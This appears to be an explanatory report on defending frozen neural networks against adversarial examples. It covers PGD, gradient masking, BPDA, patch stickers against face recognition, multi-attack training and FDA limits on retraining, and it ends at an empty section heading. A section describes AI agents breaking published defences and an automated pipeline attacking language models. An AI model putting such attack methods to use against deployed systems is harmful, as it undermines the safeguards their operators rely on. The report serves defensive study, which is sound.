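# Offline adversarial training and online defences for neural networks that cannot be retrained in service

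## What does it mean to defend a neural network that cannot be retrained?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually only slightly, so that a neural network gets it wrong. In the best-known cases, a change to a photograph's pixels that no person would notice can make a network mislabel it. Other inputs, such as code, can also be altered this way. In *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019) took a Java function that sorts a list and renamed one variable from "array" to "ttypes", which did not change how the program worked. A network trained to predict function names had predicted "sort" with 98.54% probability before the renaming, and predicted "contains" with 99.97% probability after it.

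The standard defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack a network while training it, before release, so that it learns to classify the attacked inputs correctly. In service, the network may meet an attack that its training did not cover, when nobody can quickly change its weights, the numbers that training sets and every output depends on. Sometimes nobody can change them at all. A deployed network whose weights and architecture stay fixed is called a *frozen model*.

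The operator of a neural network that cannot be retrained can still protect it with a *plug-in defence*, a component placed before, beside or after the frozen model. One kind, the *purifier*, tries to remove the attack from an input before the model receives it. Another, the *detector*, flags or refuses suspicious inputs without correcting them. Some plug-ins are small networks that engineers train quickly once an attack has appeared, a task known as the Rapid Plug-in Defender problem. Yefet and colleagues likewise divide their defences for models of code into those that retrain the model and "modular" ones that go in front of an existing model.

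### Adversarial examples and threat models

Write $x$ for an input, $c(x)$ for the label the network gives it and $c^*(x)$ for its true label. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define an adversarial example as an input $x'$ at a small distance from $x$ for which $c(x') \neq c^*(x)$. The distance must be limited because otherwise an attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, and no classifier would be robust. Every claim of robustness therefore needs a *threat model*, a statement of what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows.

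The threat to a system in service also depends on where the attacker gets in. Gupta and Dasgupta (2021), in *Who is Responsible for Adversarial Defense?*, review the possible entry points: the physical scene, the sensor, the data channel and the server. Faint noise on a printed sign often does not survive printing and changing light. An attacker who controls the channel or the server could usually alter the network's output directly and would have little need for an adversarial example. They therefore judged that such attacks did not yet call for much beyond ordinary cybersecurity practice. That seems fair for faint noise in front of a camera, but it is less convincing for a service that accepts image files from anyone, because the noise arrives intact.

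*Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered inputs that a network classifies correctly. *Robust accuracy* is the share that it still classifies correctly under a given attack. Ideally, robust accuracy would cover every perturbation the threat model allows, but computing that figure exactly is in general intractable, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers. For the usual limits on perturbation size, it is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer. Researchers therefore run particular attacks and measure accuracy under those. The result is an upper bound on the true figure, and a weak attack makes the network look more robust than it is.

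### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss small, where the loss $L$ measures how wrong the network is on an input $x$ with correct label $y$. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that average:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

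The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains the perturbations that the threat model allows. For each image, the inner maximization finds the perturbation $\delta$ in $\mathcal{S}$ that gives the highest loss, which is the problem of attacking the network. The outer minimization finds weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average over the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. If the loss is low for every $\delta$ in $\mathcal{S}$, no allowed attack will fool the network, but this guarantee does not cover perturbations outside $\mathcal{S}$.

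Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the usual approach is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which improves the attack in small steps. Despite its name it climbs here, since the attacker wants the loss to rise. One step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

Suppose a pixel has brightness 0.500 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attacker may change any pixel by at most 8/255 (about 0.031), using a step size $\alpha$ of 2/255 (about 0.008). The attacker computes the gradient, which shows whether brightening each pixel would raise or lower the loss. Suppose brightening this pixel would raise it. The sign function keeps only the direction of the change, so the pixel moves one full step, to 0.508, and every other pixel with a nonzero gradient moves up or down by the same amount. The projection $\Pi$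 then moves any pixel that has left its permitted range, here 0.469 to 0.531, back to the nearest limit. After one step the pixel is still within its range, so the projection leaves it unchanged. After four steps in the same direction the pixel reaches 0.531. A fifth would take it to 0.539, and the projection would return it to 0.531. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of the full permitted size.

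During training, the developer replaces each image in a batch with its attacked version and updates the weights on these images as usual. The attacks become less effective as the weights change, so the developer has to compute new ones.

PGD might not find the true maximum of the loss, because the loss surface has many separate peaks and PGD might stop on a low one. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around single images and found that the final losses lay close together, without outliers. They conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients alone will do much better. They concede that isolated higher peaks may exist, so the argument remains empirical, but it has held up reasonably well. Their network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried, and Athalye and colleagues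 measured 47% when they attacked the same defence with their own methods.

### What the attacker may change

Most of the research concerns *bounded perturbations*, changes whose size stays below a fixed limit under some norm. The ℓ∞ norm, used in the example above, measures the largest change to any one pixel value, so the attacker can alter every pixel a little. The ℓ2 norm measures the Euclidean length of the whole change, so a larger alteration in one place leaves less room for changes elsewhere. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes, so the attacker can concentrate almost the entire change in a handful of pixels. The leaderboard of Croce and colleagues uses limits of 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, and 4/255 for ℓ∞ on the larger photographs in ImageNet. These limits are small enough that the true label should stay the same. Croce and colleagues consider robustness to such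 perturbations necessary but not sufficient.

Other attacks fall outside this framework. Xiao and colleagues introduced StAdv in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (2018), which shifts pixels in space instead of adding noise to their values. The attacker optimises a flow field that gives each pixel a small displacement, with one term in the objective to fool the classifier and another to penalise local distortion. A straight line may come out very slightly bent. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes a human study in which people found the results closer to the originals than images from norm-bounded attacks. The change can still be large in ℓ∞, because a dark pixel at an edge may land where a bright one used to be.

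ReColor, which its inventors call ReColorAdv, alters an image's colours. *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (2019) contrasts it with additive noise, which turns $(x_1,\ldots,x_n)$ into $(x_1+\delta_1,\ldots,x_n+\delta_n)$, with a separate change for each pixel. A functional attack instead produces $(f(x_1),\ldots,f(x_n))$, applying the same function to every pixel, so all pixels of a given red shift to the same slightly different red. Uniform changes like this are hard to notice, which lets the attacker make larger ones. Combined with other attacks, ReColor reduced the accuracy of one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier to 3.6%.

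In a patch attack, the attacker does not try to hide the change to the image. They can alter a small region in any way but nothing outside it, which makes the attack practical as a printed sticker. In *Perturbation Inactivation Based Adversarial Defense for Face Recognition*, Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2022) designed a 20 by 72 pixel sticker for the forehead and added it to photographs of 1,000 different people. Before the sticker was added, an unprotected recogniser distinguished all 1,000 from a chosen target person. Afterwards, it matched 74.4% of them to that person.

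Adversarial training does not target backdoors or tampered weights. In a backdoor attack, someone corrupts the training data or the model before deployment so that the network misbehaves whenever an input carries a certain trigger. In weight tampering, the attacker edits the stored numbers of a finished model, for instance by flipping a few bits, and every later input then passes through the damaged network. *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* (Duan, Bai and Yang, 2026) presents PARDEF, a defence against such tampering that needs no retraining. It combines a secret rearrangement of the network's channels, an error-correcting code for the stored weights, and extra computation for uncertain predictions. PARDEF covers tampering done before the system loads the model, and its strongest guarantees require hardware with a protected area for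 the secret key.

### What the attacker knows

In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows the architecture and weights and can compute gradients. Athalye and colleagues assume the attacker also knows the defence, except for the random numbers that a randomised defence will draw at test time. In a *black-box* attack the weights are hidden, but papers differ on what the attacker still has. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (Bender, Li and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the attacker has the training data and the loss function, and trains a stand-in network to attack. Other black-box attackers have neither, so they send the model many queries and observe its answers.

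The stand-in works because adversarial examples often carry over from one network to another. An attack that relies on this is a *transfer attack*. The term also covers examples that an attacker builds on the undefended model and then uses against the defended one, which is the most important case for plug-in defences. An *adaptive attack* uses knowledge of the defence to target the defended system as a whole. If $M$ is the bare model and $M^*$ is the defended model, the transfer attacker looks for the perturbation that does the most damage to $M$, and the adaptive attacker looks for the one that does the most damage to $M^*$.

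The difference can be very large. Ren and colleagues made some forehead stickers to fool the bare recogniser and others to fool the defended one. Switching to stickers made for the defended recogniser raised false matches from 4.1% to 34.9% with MagNet, an earlier purifier, and from 6.6% to 48.5% with a recogniser hardened by adversarial training. With the team's own purifier, false matches rose only from 2.4% to 7.2%, but the team also designed the attack on it, and someone with more interest in breaking it might get further.

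### Gradient masking

White-box attacks such as PGD need a useful gradient to find adversarial examples. A defence that spoils the gradient can therefore look strong even though other search methods can still find those examples, a problem known as *gradient masking*.

Gradients can vanish by accident, without any defence mechanism, as *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) shows. A classifier produces a score for each class and picks the highest. Multiplying all scores by a large constant leaves every decision the same, but it pushes the probability of the winning class so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient of the usual loss to zero. In one published CIFAR-10 model, the gradient had vanished for almost every pixel and PGD made no progress. Dividing the scores by a constant made the attack work,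 and robust accuracy dropped.

In the defences that Athalye and colleagues examined, the cause was usually part of the design. Some contained a step with no usable derivative, such as rounding pixel values. Some transformed the input at random, so the gradient from one run was unreliable for the next. Others fed the input through a long loop of computations that made the gradient vanish or explode.

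Two remedies are now routine in testing. If the defence is random, the attacker runs it many times and averages the gradients, a technique called expectation over transformation. If the defence blocks the gradient, the attacker runs the real defence in the forward pass but substitutes a differentiable function when computing the gradient in the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues named this backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The substitute can be very crude for a purifier, which is supposed to return an image close to the one it received. The attacker can compute the gradient as if the purifier had returned the image unchanged. This gradient is somewhat wrong at each step, but following it for many steps still leads to an adversarial example.

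They used these tools to examine nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose inventors claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on masked gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partially, in each case within the threat model that the inventors had chosen. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training.

Three signs suggest gradient masking: one-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones, black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones despite having less information, or removing the limit on the perturbation does not reduce accuracy to zero. No single sign is conclusive, but a defence that shows them needs a harder test.

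### AutoAttack and union accuracy

Because so many published figures had proved too high, Croce and Hein assembled AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with nothing for the evaluator to tune. Two are versions of PGD that halve their step size and return to the best point so far whenever progress stalls. One of these uses the ordinary loss, and the other uses a loss unaffected by the rescaling of scores described above. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the decision. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, only the model's outputs, up to 5,000 per image. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the published one for all but two of more than 50 models from 35 papers, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. Croce and Hein propose it as a minimum test for new defences.

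AutoAttack is only a minimum test, especially for plug-in defences. The RobustBench leaderboard, which uses it, at first accepted only models that have generally nonzero gradients, use no randomness and run no optimisation loop while classifying. Many purifiers don't meet these conditions. Croce and colleagues explain that no standard test works reliably on such models, so someone has to design an adaptive attack for each one.

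AutoAttack runs its four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the earlier attacks failed to break, and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. The result is a *union accuracy*, the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly under every attack in a set. It can be far lower than the accuracy under any single attack. Suppose a model classifies ten clean images correctly, attack A breaks images 1 to 3, and attack B breaks images 3 to 6. The model classifies seven images correctly under A and six under B, but only four under both.

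| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under attack A | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 70% |
| Under attack B | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 60% |
| Under both | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 40% |

The average of the two accuracies is 65%, but only images 7 to 10 survive both attacks, so an attacker who can try A and then B succeeds on the other six. Accuracy against the union of the two attacks is therefore 40%. The individual accuracies do not determine this figure. It would have been 60% if B had broken every image that A broke plus one more, and 30% if the attacks had broken no images in common. An average suits damage that nobody chooses, such as fog or camera noise, and RobustBench averages over corruptions of that sort. Accuracy against the union is the relevant measure when someone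 chooses the attack.

### Why a model may be frozen

Gupta and Dasgupta point out that a developer who relies on retraining has to repeat it whenever new attack samples turn up, and then update every copy already in the field. Even a single run of adversarial training takes a lot of computation, because each round of weight updates requires generating new attacks.

Compression makes retraining harder. Developers often compress a network for a camera or a phone by pruning it, which deletes weights that contribute little, or by converting it to lower-precision numbers. To retrain it properly, they may have to return to the full-size network, train that, compress it again and repeat the tests. The compressed network may also be a poor candidate for adversarial training, because compression reduces capacity, and Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs significantly more capacity to withstand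 strong attacks than to classify clean images.

In other cases the weights belong to somebody else. A company that buys face recognition as a service sends images to the supplier, which keeps the network and returns answers. Ren and colleagues put their purifier in front of four such services, from Amazon, Microsoft, Baidu and Face++, without further training. All four performed better on a database of attacked face images.

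Approval rules can also restrict retraining, and those for medical devices are the clearest. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises the version of a device that its maker has tested. Federal regulations generally require the maker to file a new submission when a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, a duty restated in the December 2024 text of FDA's non-binding guidance on AI-enabled devices. Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a maker can submit a plan in advance that describes the intended modifications, the methods for developing and validating them, and their likely impact. Once FDA has authorised the plan, changes that follow it need no further submission.

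Few makers use this route. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 43 of 794 AI-enabled devices authorised by the FDA from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%, had such a plan. According to *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026), AI devices on the market are generally locked after authorisation. The European Union's AI Act also allows for predetermined changes, but *AEGIS* finds no European procedure yet that corresponds to the American one.

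Even with a plan, an update is slow. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* lists the conditions for an update that Fibresolve, a system that helps diagnose a lung disease, went through. The retrained model had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original, on test patients who were not in the training data, and do no worse than the original in subgroups. A plan also has to specify the change in advance, which is awkward when the change responds to an attack that nobody has seen yet.

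According to the Digital Medicine Society's (DiMe) summary of FDA's older guidance on software changes, a cybersecurity update generally needs no new submission if it only strengthens security and does not affect the device's performance. Adversarial retraining will seldom qualify, because it changes the weights and tends to reduce clean accuracy. A plug-in defence is not automatically exempt either. A purifier that alters every scan before the frozen model reads it may well change the device's performance, even though the model's weights stay the same.

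### "Offline" and "online"

An *offline* defence is completed before deployment, and its result is stored in the model's weights. Adversarial training is the main example. An *online* defence, such as a purifier or detector, protects the running system by acting on live inputs, and can do so without changing the model's weights. It is still online if developers trained it beforehand.

Researchers also use "offline" and "online" in other senses, which can mislead readers. Bender and colleagues use both words for kinds of training that finish before deployment. Their "online adversarial training" generates fresh attacks against the network as it learns, while their "offline" version computes the attacks once, on another network, and adds them to the training set. Ren and colleagues use the words to describe the attacker. "Offline defense" means that the attacker built the examples on the unprotected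 model and knew of no defence, which corresponds to a transfer attack. "Online defense" means that the attacker targets the defended model, which corresponds to an adaptive attack. MagNet's 4.1% against the forehead sticker is therefore an "offline" result in their tables, although MagNet cleans images while the system is running.

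## Why does a network trained against one attack fail against others?

Developers of an offline defence have to decide in advance which attacks to prepare for. In adversarial training, they do this by choosing $\mathcal{S}$, the set of allowed perturbations. Training lowers the loss at the worst points the search finds in $\mathcal{S}$, and the loss anywhere else has no effect on the objective. The network may still do well just outside $\mathcal{S}$, because similar inputs often get similar outputs, but the training gives no reason to expect this further away.

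Even two sets that contain only faint noise can each include perturbations that lie far outside the other. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. An attacker with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 can change every value by that amount. The ℓ2 length of this change is $(8/255) \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74$, more than three times the usual ℓ2 limit of 0.5. An attacker with the ℓ2 limit can instead change a single colour value by 0.5, about sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit.

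Spatial attacks such as StAdv easily produce images outside both sets, since changing a single edge pixel from 0.1 to 0.9 exceeds both limits. Developers can't solve this by raising the limits until the sets include every attack's images. With an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5, an attacker could turn every image the same grey, and no classifier could tell them apart.

### MultiRobustBench

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) was the first large measurement of this problem. It distinguishes the set $K$ of attacks a network will face from the set $K_{\text{learner}}$ its developers use in training. Most earlier work on several attacks at once assumed the two sets were the same. In service they usually overlap only in part, since an attacker can use new attacks as well as known ones. They may also have nothing in common, as when developers prepare for faint noise and the attacker uses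 a patch.

Dai and colleagues tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against 180 attacks, covering nine types at 20 strengths each. No model had trained on all nine types. They included ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ noise, StAdv, ReColor and elastic attacks, which warp the image. Another used LPIPS, a measure of image difference that matches human perception better than the norms do.

Raw accuracies are hard to compare across such a mixture, because some attacks would defeat any network. Dai and colleagues therefore compare each model with a specialist. For a model $h$ and an attack $P$, the *competitiveness ratio* is

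$$\mathrm{CR}(h,P) = 100 \times \frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)}$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}(h,P)$ is the model's accuracy under the attack and $\mathrm{acc}^*(P)$ is the best accuracy any model could reach. That best accuracy is unknown, so the estimate for it is the accuracy of a specialist, a ResNet-18 (a fairly small standard network) adversarially trained on $P$ alone. Suppose the specialist keeps 60% accuracy under one attack and the model keeps 30%. The ratio, as a percentage, is 50. If the specialist keeps 40% under a second attack and the model keeps 2%, the ratio is 5. The model's average score over the two attacks is 27.5 and its worst-case score is 5.

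The highest average score among the 16 models was 67.76, so defences had made real progress on the average attack. The highest worst-case score was 3.30. Because a specialist's accuracy cannot exceed 100%, all 16 models classified at most 3.3% of images correctly under their worst attack, which is worse than the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes. The strength of the attack does not explain this, because the specialist did far better against the same attack at the same strength.

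The model with the best average had trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ noise together. The model with the second-best average, 65.44, had trained on ℓ2 noise alone but with a million extra synthetic images. A model trained on LPIPS attacks had the best worst-case score, but its clean accuracy was 72.47%, compared with 88.87% for the model with the best average. Spatial attacks were generally the hardest. No model averaged more than 38.48 against elastic attacks or 50.35 against StAdv.

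Dai and colleagues also tested longer training, extra synthetic data and larger networks. For models trained on LPIPS attacks, longer training raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score because the models did worse against elastic attacks. Extra synthetic data improved the average score but barely changed the worst-case score. Larger networks did worse than smaller ones, both on clean images and under attack, and Dai and colleagues suspect that the larger networks overfit to the attacks used in training. Mądry and colleagues' advice to use larger networks, which was based on tests with the attack used in training, may therefore not apply to unseen attacks.

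The benchmark covers only small images and only defences built into the weights. Its entry conditions resemble those of RobustBench, so it also excludes many purifiers. Its results are strong evidence of a gap in adversarial training, but they do not show whether a plug-in would do better.

### Robust generalisation in 2025

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) reports more hopeful results, for a narrower range of attacks. The study adapted 40 networks pretrained on large image collections to six smaller datasets. It used two training objectives and three ways of adapting the weights, which made 1,440 configurations, all trained against ℓ∞ noise of at most 4/255. It then measured accuracy on clean images, on common corruptions such as blur and snow, and under AutoAttack with ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits.

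On two of the six datasets, one of everyday objects and one of satellite images, the best configuration kept more than 80% accuracy on each of the five tests. The best configuration overall, a convolutional network trained with TRADES, averaged about 66% across all datasets and tests. TRADES combines the ordinary loss on clean images with a penalty for changes in the network's output when those images are attacked.

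Networks that were more robust to one kind of perturbation also tended to be more robust to others. Across the 80 pairings of network and objective that were trained most fully, the correlation between accuracies on different tests averaged about 0.8. A pairing that ranked high on one test usually ranked high on the rest, though its accuracy on them could still be much lower. The correlation was stronger among large networks (0.85) than among small ones (0.61), and large networks also performed better. That conflicts with Dai and colleagues' finding on size, but the two studies differ in their networks, their data and above all their test attacks.

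The 2025 tests contained no StAdv, ReColor or patch attack. One of the corruptions was an elastic distortion, but it was not optimised to fool the network. Good preparation against one kind of bounded noise can also protect against other kinds, at least on favourable datasets, but this does not overturn the poor worst-case results in MultiRobustBench. The study also reports accuracy separately for each type of perturbation, not union accuracy across them. The robust training took about ten times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning, because each training attack took ten steps.

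### The fixed model as a "sitting duck"

Goodfellow (2019) argues in *A Research Agenda* that even if developers covered every type of attack reasonably well, the network would still be vulnerable because it stays the same. Robust accuracy is an average over images that nobody chose for being easy to attack. An attacker who can choose the image can search for one that the network gets wrong and submit it repeatedly.

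The simplest version requires no perturbation at all. If a classifier gets a share $r$ of ordinary images wrong, an attacker who submits random images needs $1/r$ tries on average to find a mistake. Over $m$ submissions, the resulting error rate is approximately

$$\tilde{r} = \frac{m - 1/r}{m}$$

With a 2% error rate and 10,000 submissions, the attacker finds a mistake after about 50 tries and repeats it 9,950 times, so the classifier gets about 99.5% of all submissions wrong. To keep that share to 5%, the classifier would need an ordinary error rate of roughly one in 10,000. Even then, $\tilde{r}$ would approach 1 as the submissions continue. Adversarial training does not help here and may make things slightly worse, because it often increases mistakes on clean images.

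Randomness helps only in part. If a randomised classifier favours a wrong class for even one input, it gets that input wrong at least half the time, and the attacker can keep submitting it. Refusing doubtful inputs lowers $r$, but the argument holds for any $r$ above zero. Goodfellow concludes that any fixed model is a "sitting duck" and that models will have to keep changing after deployment. His toy example, a classifier that remembers every input and refuses repeats, is meant only to show that a changing defence can stop an attack that no fixed defence can. A little added noise would get past its exact-match rule, which would also refuse a legitimate email sent to two people. An attacker with a copy of the model could also collect many different mistakes in advance and submit each once.

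The argument also applies to a fixed plug-in defence. If a purifier $p$ stands in front of a frozen model $f$, the pair computes $f(p(x))$, which is another fixed function with its own mistakes. A detector adds refusals and a randomised purifier adds randomness, but Goodfellow's argument covers both. The operator can replace a plug-in without touching the frozen model, but this makes the defence a moving target only if the operator replaces it faster than attackers find new mistakes. Continual robust training has the same aim but updates the network itself, which is impossible with a frozen model.

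The argument matters more when an attacker can easily search for an input that works. Goodfellow compares two cases. In the first, an intruder at a guarded building with face recognition might wear glasses with a pattern designed to fool the system. If the intruder can test the glasses only by walking up to the guard, each failed attempt risks arrest, so a low error rate is a deterrent. In the second, a public website runs a detector of faked images. An attacker can upload many fakes from anonymous accounts, see which one passes, and spread it widely. A detector with 99% accuracy could still fail badly, and passing the check might make the successful fake more believable.

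If the intruder can buy the same face recogniser and test glasses on it at home, the building loses its advantage. Without a copy, the intruder can build a stand-in, but glasses that fool the stand-in may not fool the building's recogniser. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023) tested how well attacks transfer while varying the source of the training images, the network architecture and the balance between classes. Attacks worked better when attacker and defender used the same architecture, and transferred poorly to a different one. They also transferred more easily on a harder task, where the defender's model was already less accurate. Published success rates may be too high, since *TransferBench* finds that earlier tests of transfer attacks built on several stand-ins used overly optimistic conditions and neglected robust targets.

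Rate limits help for the same reason, since the basic search needs about $1/r$ queries. Goodfellow recommends them alongside a changing model. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that many threats do not justify a robust model, because an attack is unlikely or a measure outside machine learning works better. That position is reasonable for the guarded building, but the "sitting duck" argument still mostly holds for the public website, where probing takes almost no effort.

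### What adversarial training still offers

Adversarial training is still useful despite Goodfellow's argument, because many attackers cannot start from any image they like. An intruder has only their own face to work with, and a more robust recogniser reduces the share of people who could fool it with some pair of glasses. Adversarially trained networks also keep some robustness when the attacker knows everything about the model, as they did in Athalye and colleagues' tests. Because the protection is in the weights, it adds no computation or delay at run time, which matters in a vehicle.

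Most attackers in practice know less than that, and the benefit against them is less certain. Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues (2025), in *DUMB and DUMBer*, measured the benefit in about 130,000 evaluations. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, bicycles from motorbikes and men from women. For each task they varied the source of the images, the architecture, the class balance and the training method, which gave 240 combinations. One in ten used ordinary training, and the rest used one of nine kinds of adversarial training. Of the 13 attacks, seven were optimised against a stand-in or similar network, and six were simple changes such as blur or random noise.

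Their main measure is the *attack mitigation rate*, the proportion by which adversarial training reduces an attack's success rate. If an attack succeeds on 50% of images before adversarial training and 10% after it, the mitigation rate is 80%. If the success rate rises from 2% to 3%, the mitigation rate is −50%, although the network gets only one more image in a hundred wrong.

Adversarial training made the network more vulnerable in 20.53% of the evaluations, with an average rate of about −36% in those cases. Of these failures, 72.53% involved attacks that had succeeded on fewer than a fifth of images before adversarial training. Failures against the strongest attacks were rare and small, with an average rate of about −3%. The best method overall generated new, progressively stronger attacks during training. It often cut the success of strong attacks by more than 60%, but its failures, mostly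 against weaker attacks, were the most severe of any method's.

Failures were more likely when the attacker and defender used different architectures. Such pairings made up two thirds of those tested with optimised attacks but about 81% of the failures. Pairings that matched in every respect accounted for only 1.61% of the failures, though they were also about 4% of the pairings. Marchiori and colleagues call these matched cases white-box, but they built every optimised attack on a network without adversarial training. This report therefore counts them as transfer attacks, and their low failure rate does not show how the defence would perform against an adaptive attacker.

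Clean performance hardly changed, except with one method that combined two kinds of attack in training and lowered the average score by 4.26%. The usual loss of clean accuracy may have been small because only a fifth of the training images were attacked and each task had just two classes. These results suggest that adversarial training is worthwhile against transfer attacks that do serious damage, but not where the likely attacks barely work. Whether it helps may also depend on the data. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) reports that adversarial training made detectors of faked faces more robust on data like their training data, but some methods made them less robust on another dataset.

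### AI agents that break defences

A fixed defence lasts only until someone works out how to attack it, and until recently that took an expert. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measures how far AI agents can do this alone. An agent receives the code of a published defence for image classifiers and has to produce images that defeat it within a set limit on the perturbation. The benchmark contains 51 implementations from real research projects and 24 simplified ones from a teaching course. An attack counts as successful if it reduces the classifier's accuracy to less than half of its accuracy on unmodified images.

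In the first version of the study, from March 2025, the best agent broke 21% of the real implementations. By July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had reached 30%, and a combination of agents broke 37% of the real implementations and 87% of the teaching ones. Much of the difficulty was in the programming. Agents often failed to get a defence running in a form they could attack, and in the first version of the study, no agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of one software library. Messy code is poor protection because it would hardly stop a human expert. Human researchers had already broken more than thirty published defences.

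A successful attack here is not always proof that the defence is broken, because Carlini and colleagues may have run some defences with poor settings or in simplified form. The scores are also more than a year old, and newer agents probably do better. *Claudini*, by Panfilov, Romov and colleagues, describes an automated research pipeline, built on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, that devised significantly more effective attacks on language models than existing methods. In the March 2025 tests, an agent's attack on one defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74, so an attacker with access to the code could afford to try again each time an operator released a new version.

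## Can training on several attacks, or later updates, close the gap?

When training on one attack leaves a network vulnerable to others, developers can train on several attacks before release, or update the network each time a new attack appears. Both help, but union accuracy over a varied set of attacks remains low. An operator with a frozen model benefits only from training done before release, unless the update can go into a plug-in.

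### Training on the average or the worst attack

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proposed two training objectives that later studies still use as baselines. Suppose the developers know $n$ attacks, and let $A_k(x)$ be the version of image $x$ that attack $k$ produces. AVG trains on all $n$ versions of every image and gives them equal weight:

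$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} L(\theta,\, A_k(x),\, y)\Big]$$

MAX trains only on the version with the highest loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{k} L(\theta,\, A_k(x),\, y)\Big]$$

If three attacks on an image give losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 2.3, the AVG loss is 1.0 and the MAX loss is 2.3. Training on AVG devotes part of each update to attacks that the network already resists, while training on MAX uses only the third attack. Training on AVG therefore targets average accuracy across the attacks, and training on MAX targets union accuracy.

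Tramèr and Boneh tested both MAX and AVG on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 and an ℓ1 limit of 2000/255 (about 7.8). A network trained only on ℓ∞ noise kept 71.0% accuracy against that noise, and one trained only on ℓ1 noise kept 66.2% against ℓ1 noise. A single network that matched both could have a union accuracy of at most 66.2%. MAX reached 61.1%, about five points below that maximum, and AVG reached 59.4%. Both did far better than the network trained only on ℓ∞ noise, whose union accuracy was 16.4%.

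The result on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, was much worse. Networks trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together had a union accuracy of only about 50%, partly because the training produced gradient masking. Most pixels in these images are black, and the networks learned to ignore any brightness below the ℓ∞ limit. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attack can push a few pixels above that limit, but the gradient below it is zero, so gradient-based attacks have no signal to follow. The attacks used in training therefore failed and the training loss looked low, but attacks that need no gradients exposed the weakness.

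Attackers can also mix perturbation types. Tramèr and Boneh combined a scaled-down rotation and shift with scaled-down ℓ∞ noise, so that the mixture used no more than one full budget. On CIFAR-10, a MAX-trained network kept 65.7% accuracy against the union of the two attacks but only 56.0% against mixtures of them. Union accuracy covers only the individual attacks in the set, so it does not guarantee the same accuracy against their combinations.

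Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, merged the attacks into one instead of running them separately. At each iteration, their method computes a step under every norm and takes the one that raises the loss most. One of their networks kept 58.4% accuracy in the paper's own evaluation and 65.2% against the attacks and limits that Tramèr and Boneh had used. Union accuracies from different papers are rarely comparable, because they depend on which attacks are included, their limits and how thoroughly each attack searches.

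### Why robustness to one attack can cost robustness to another

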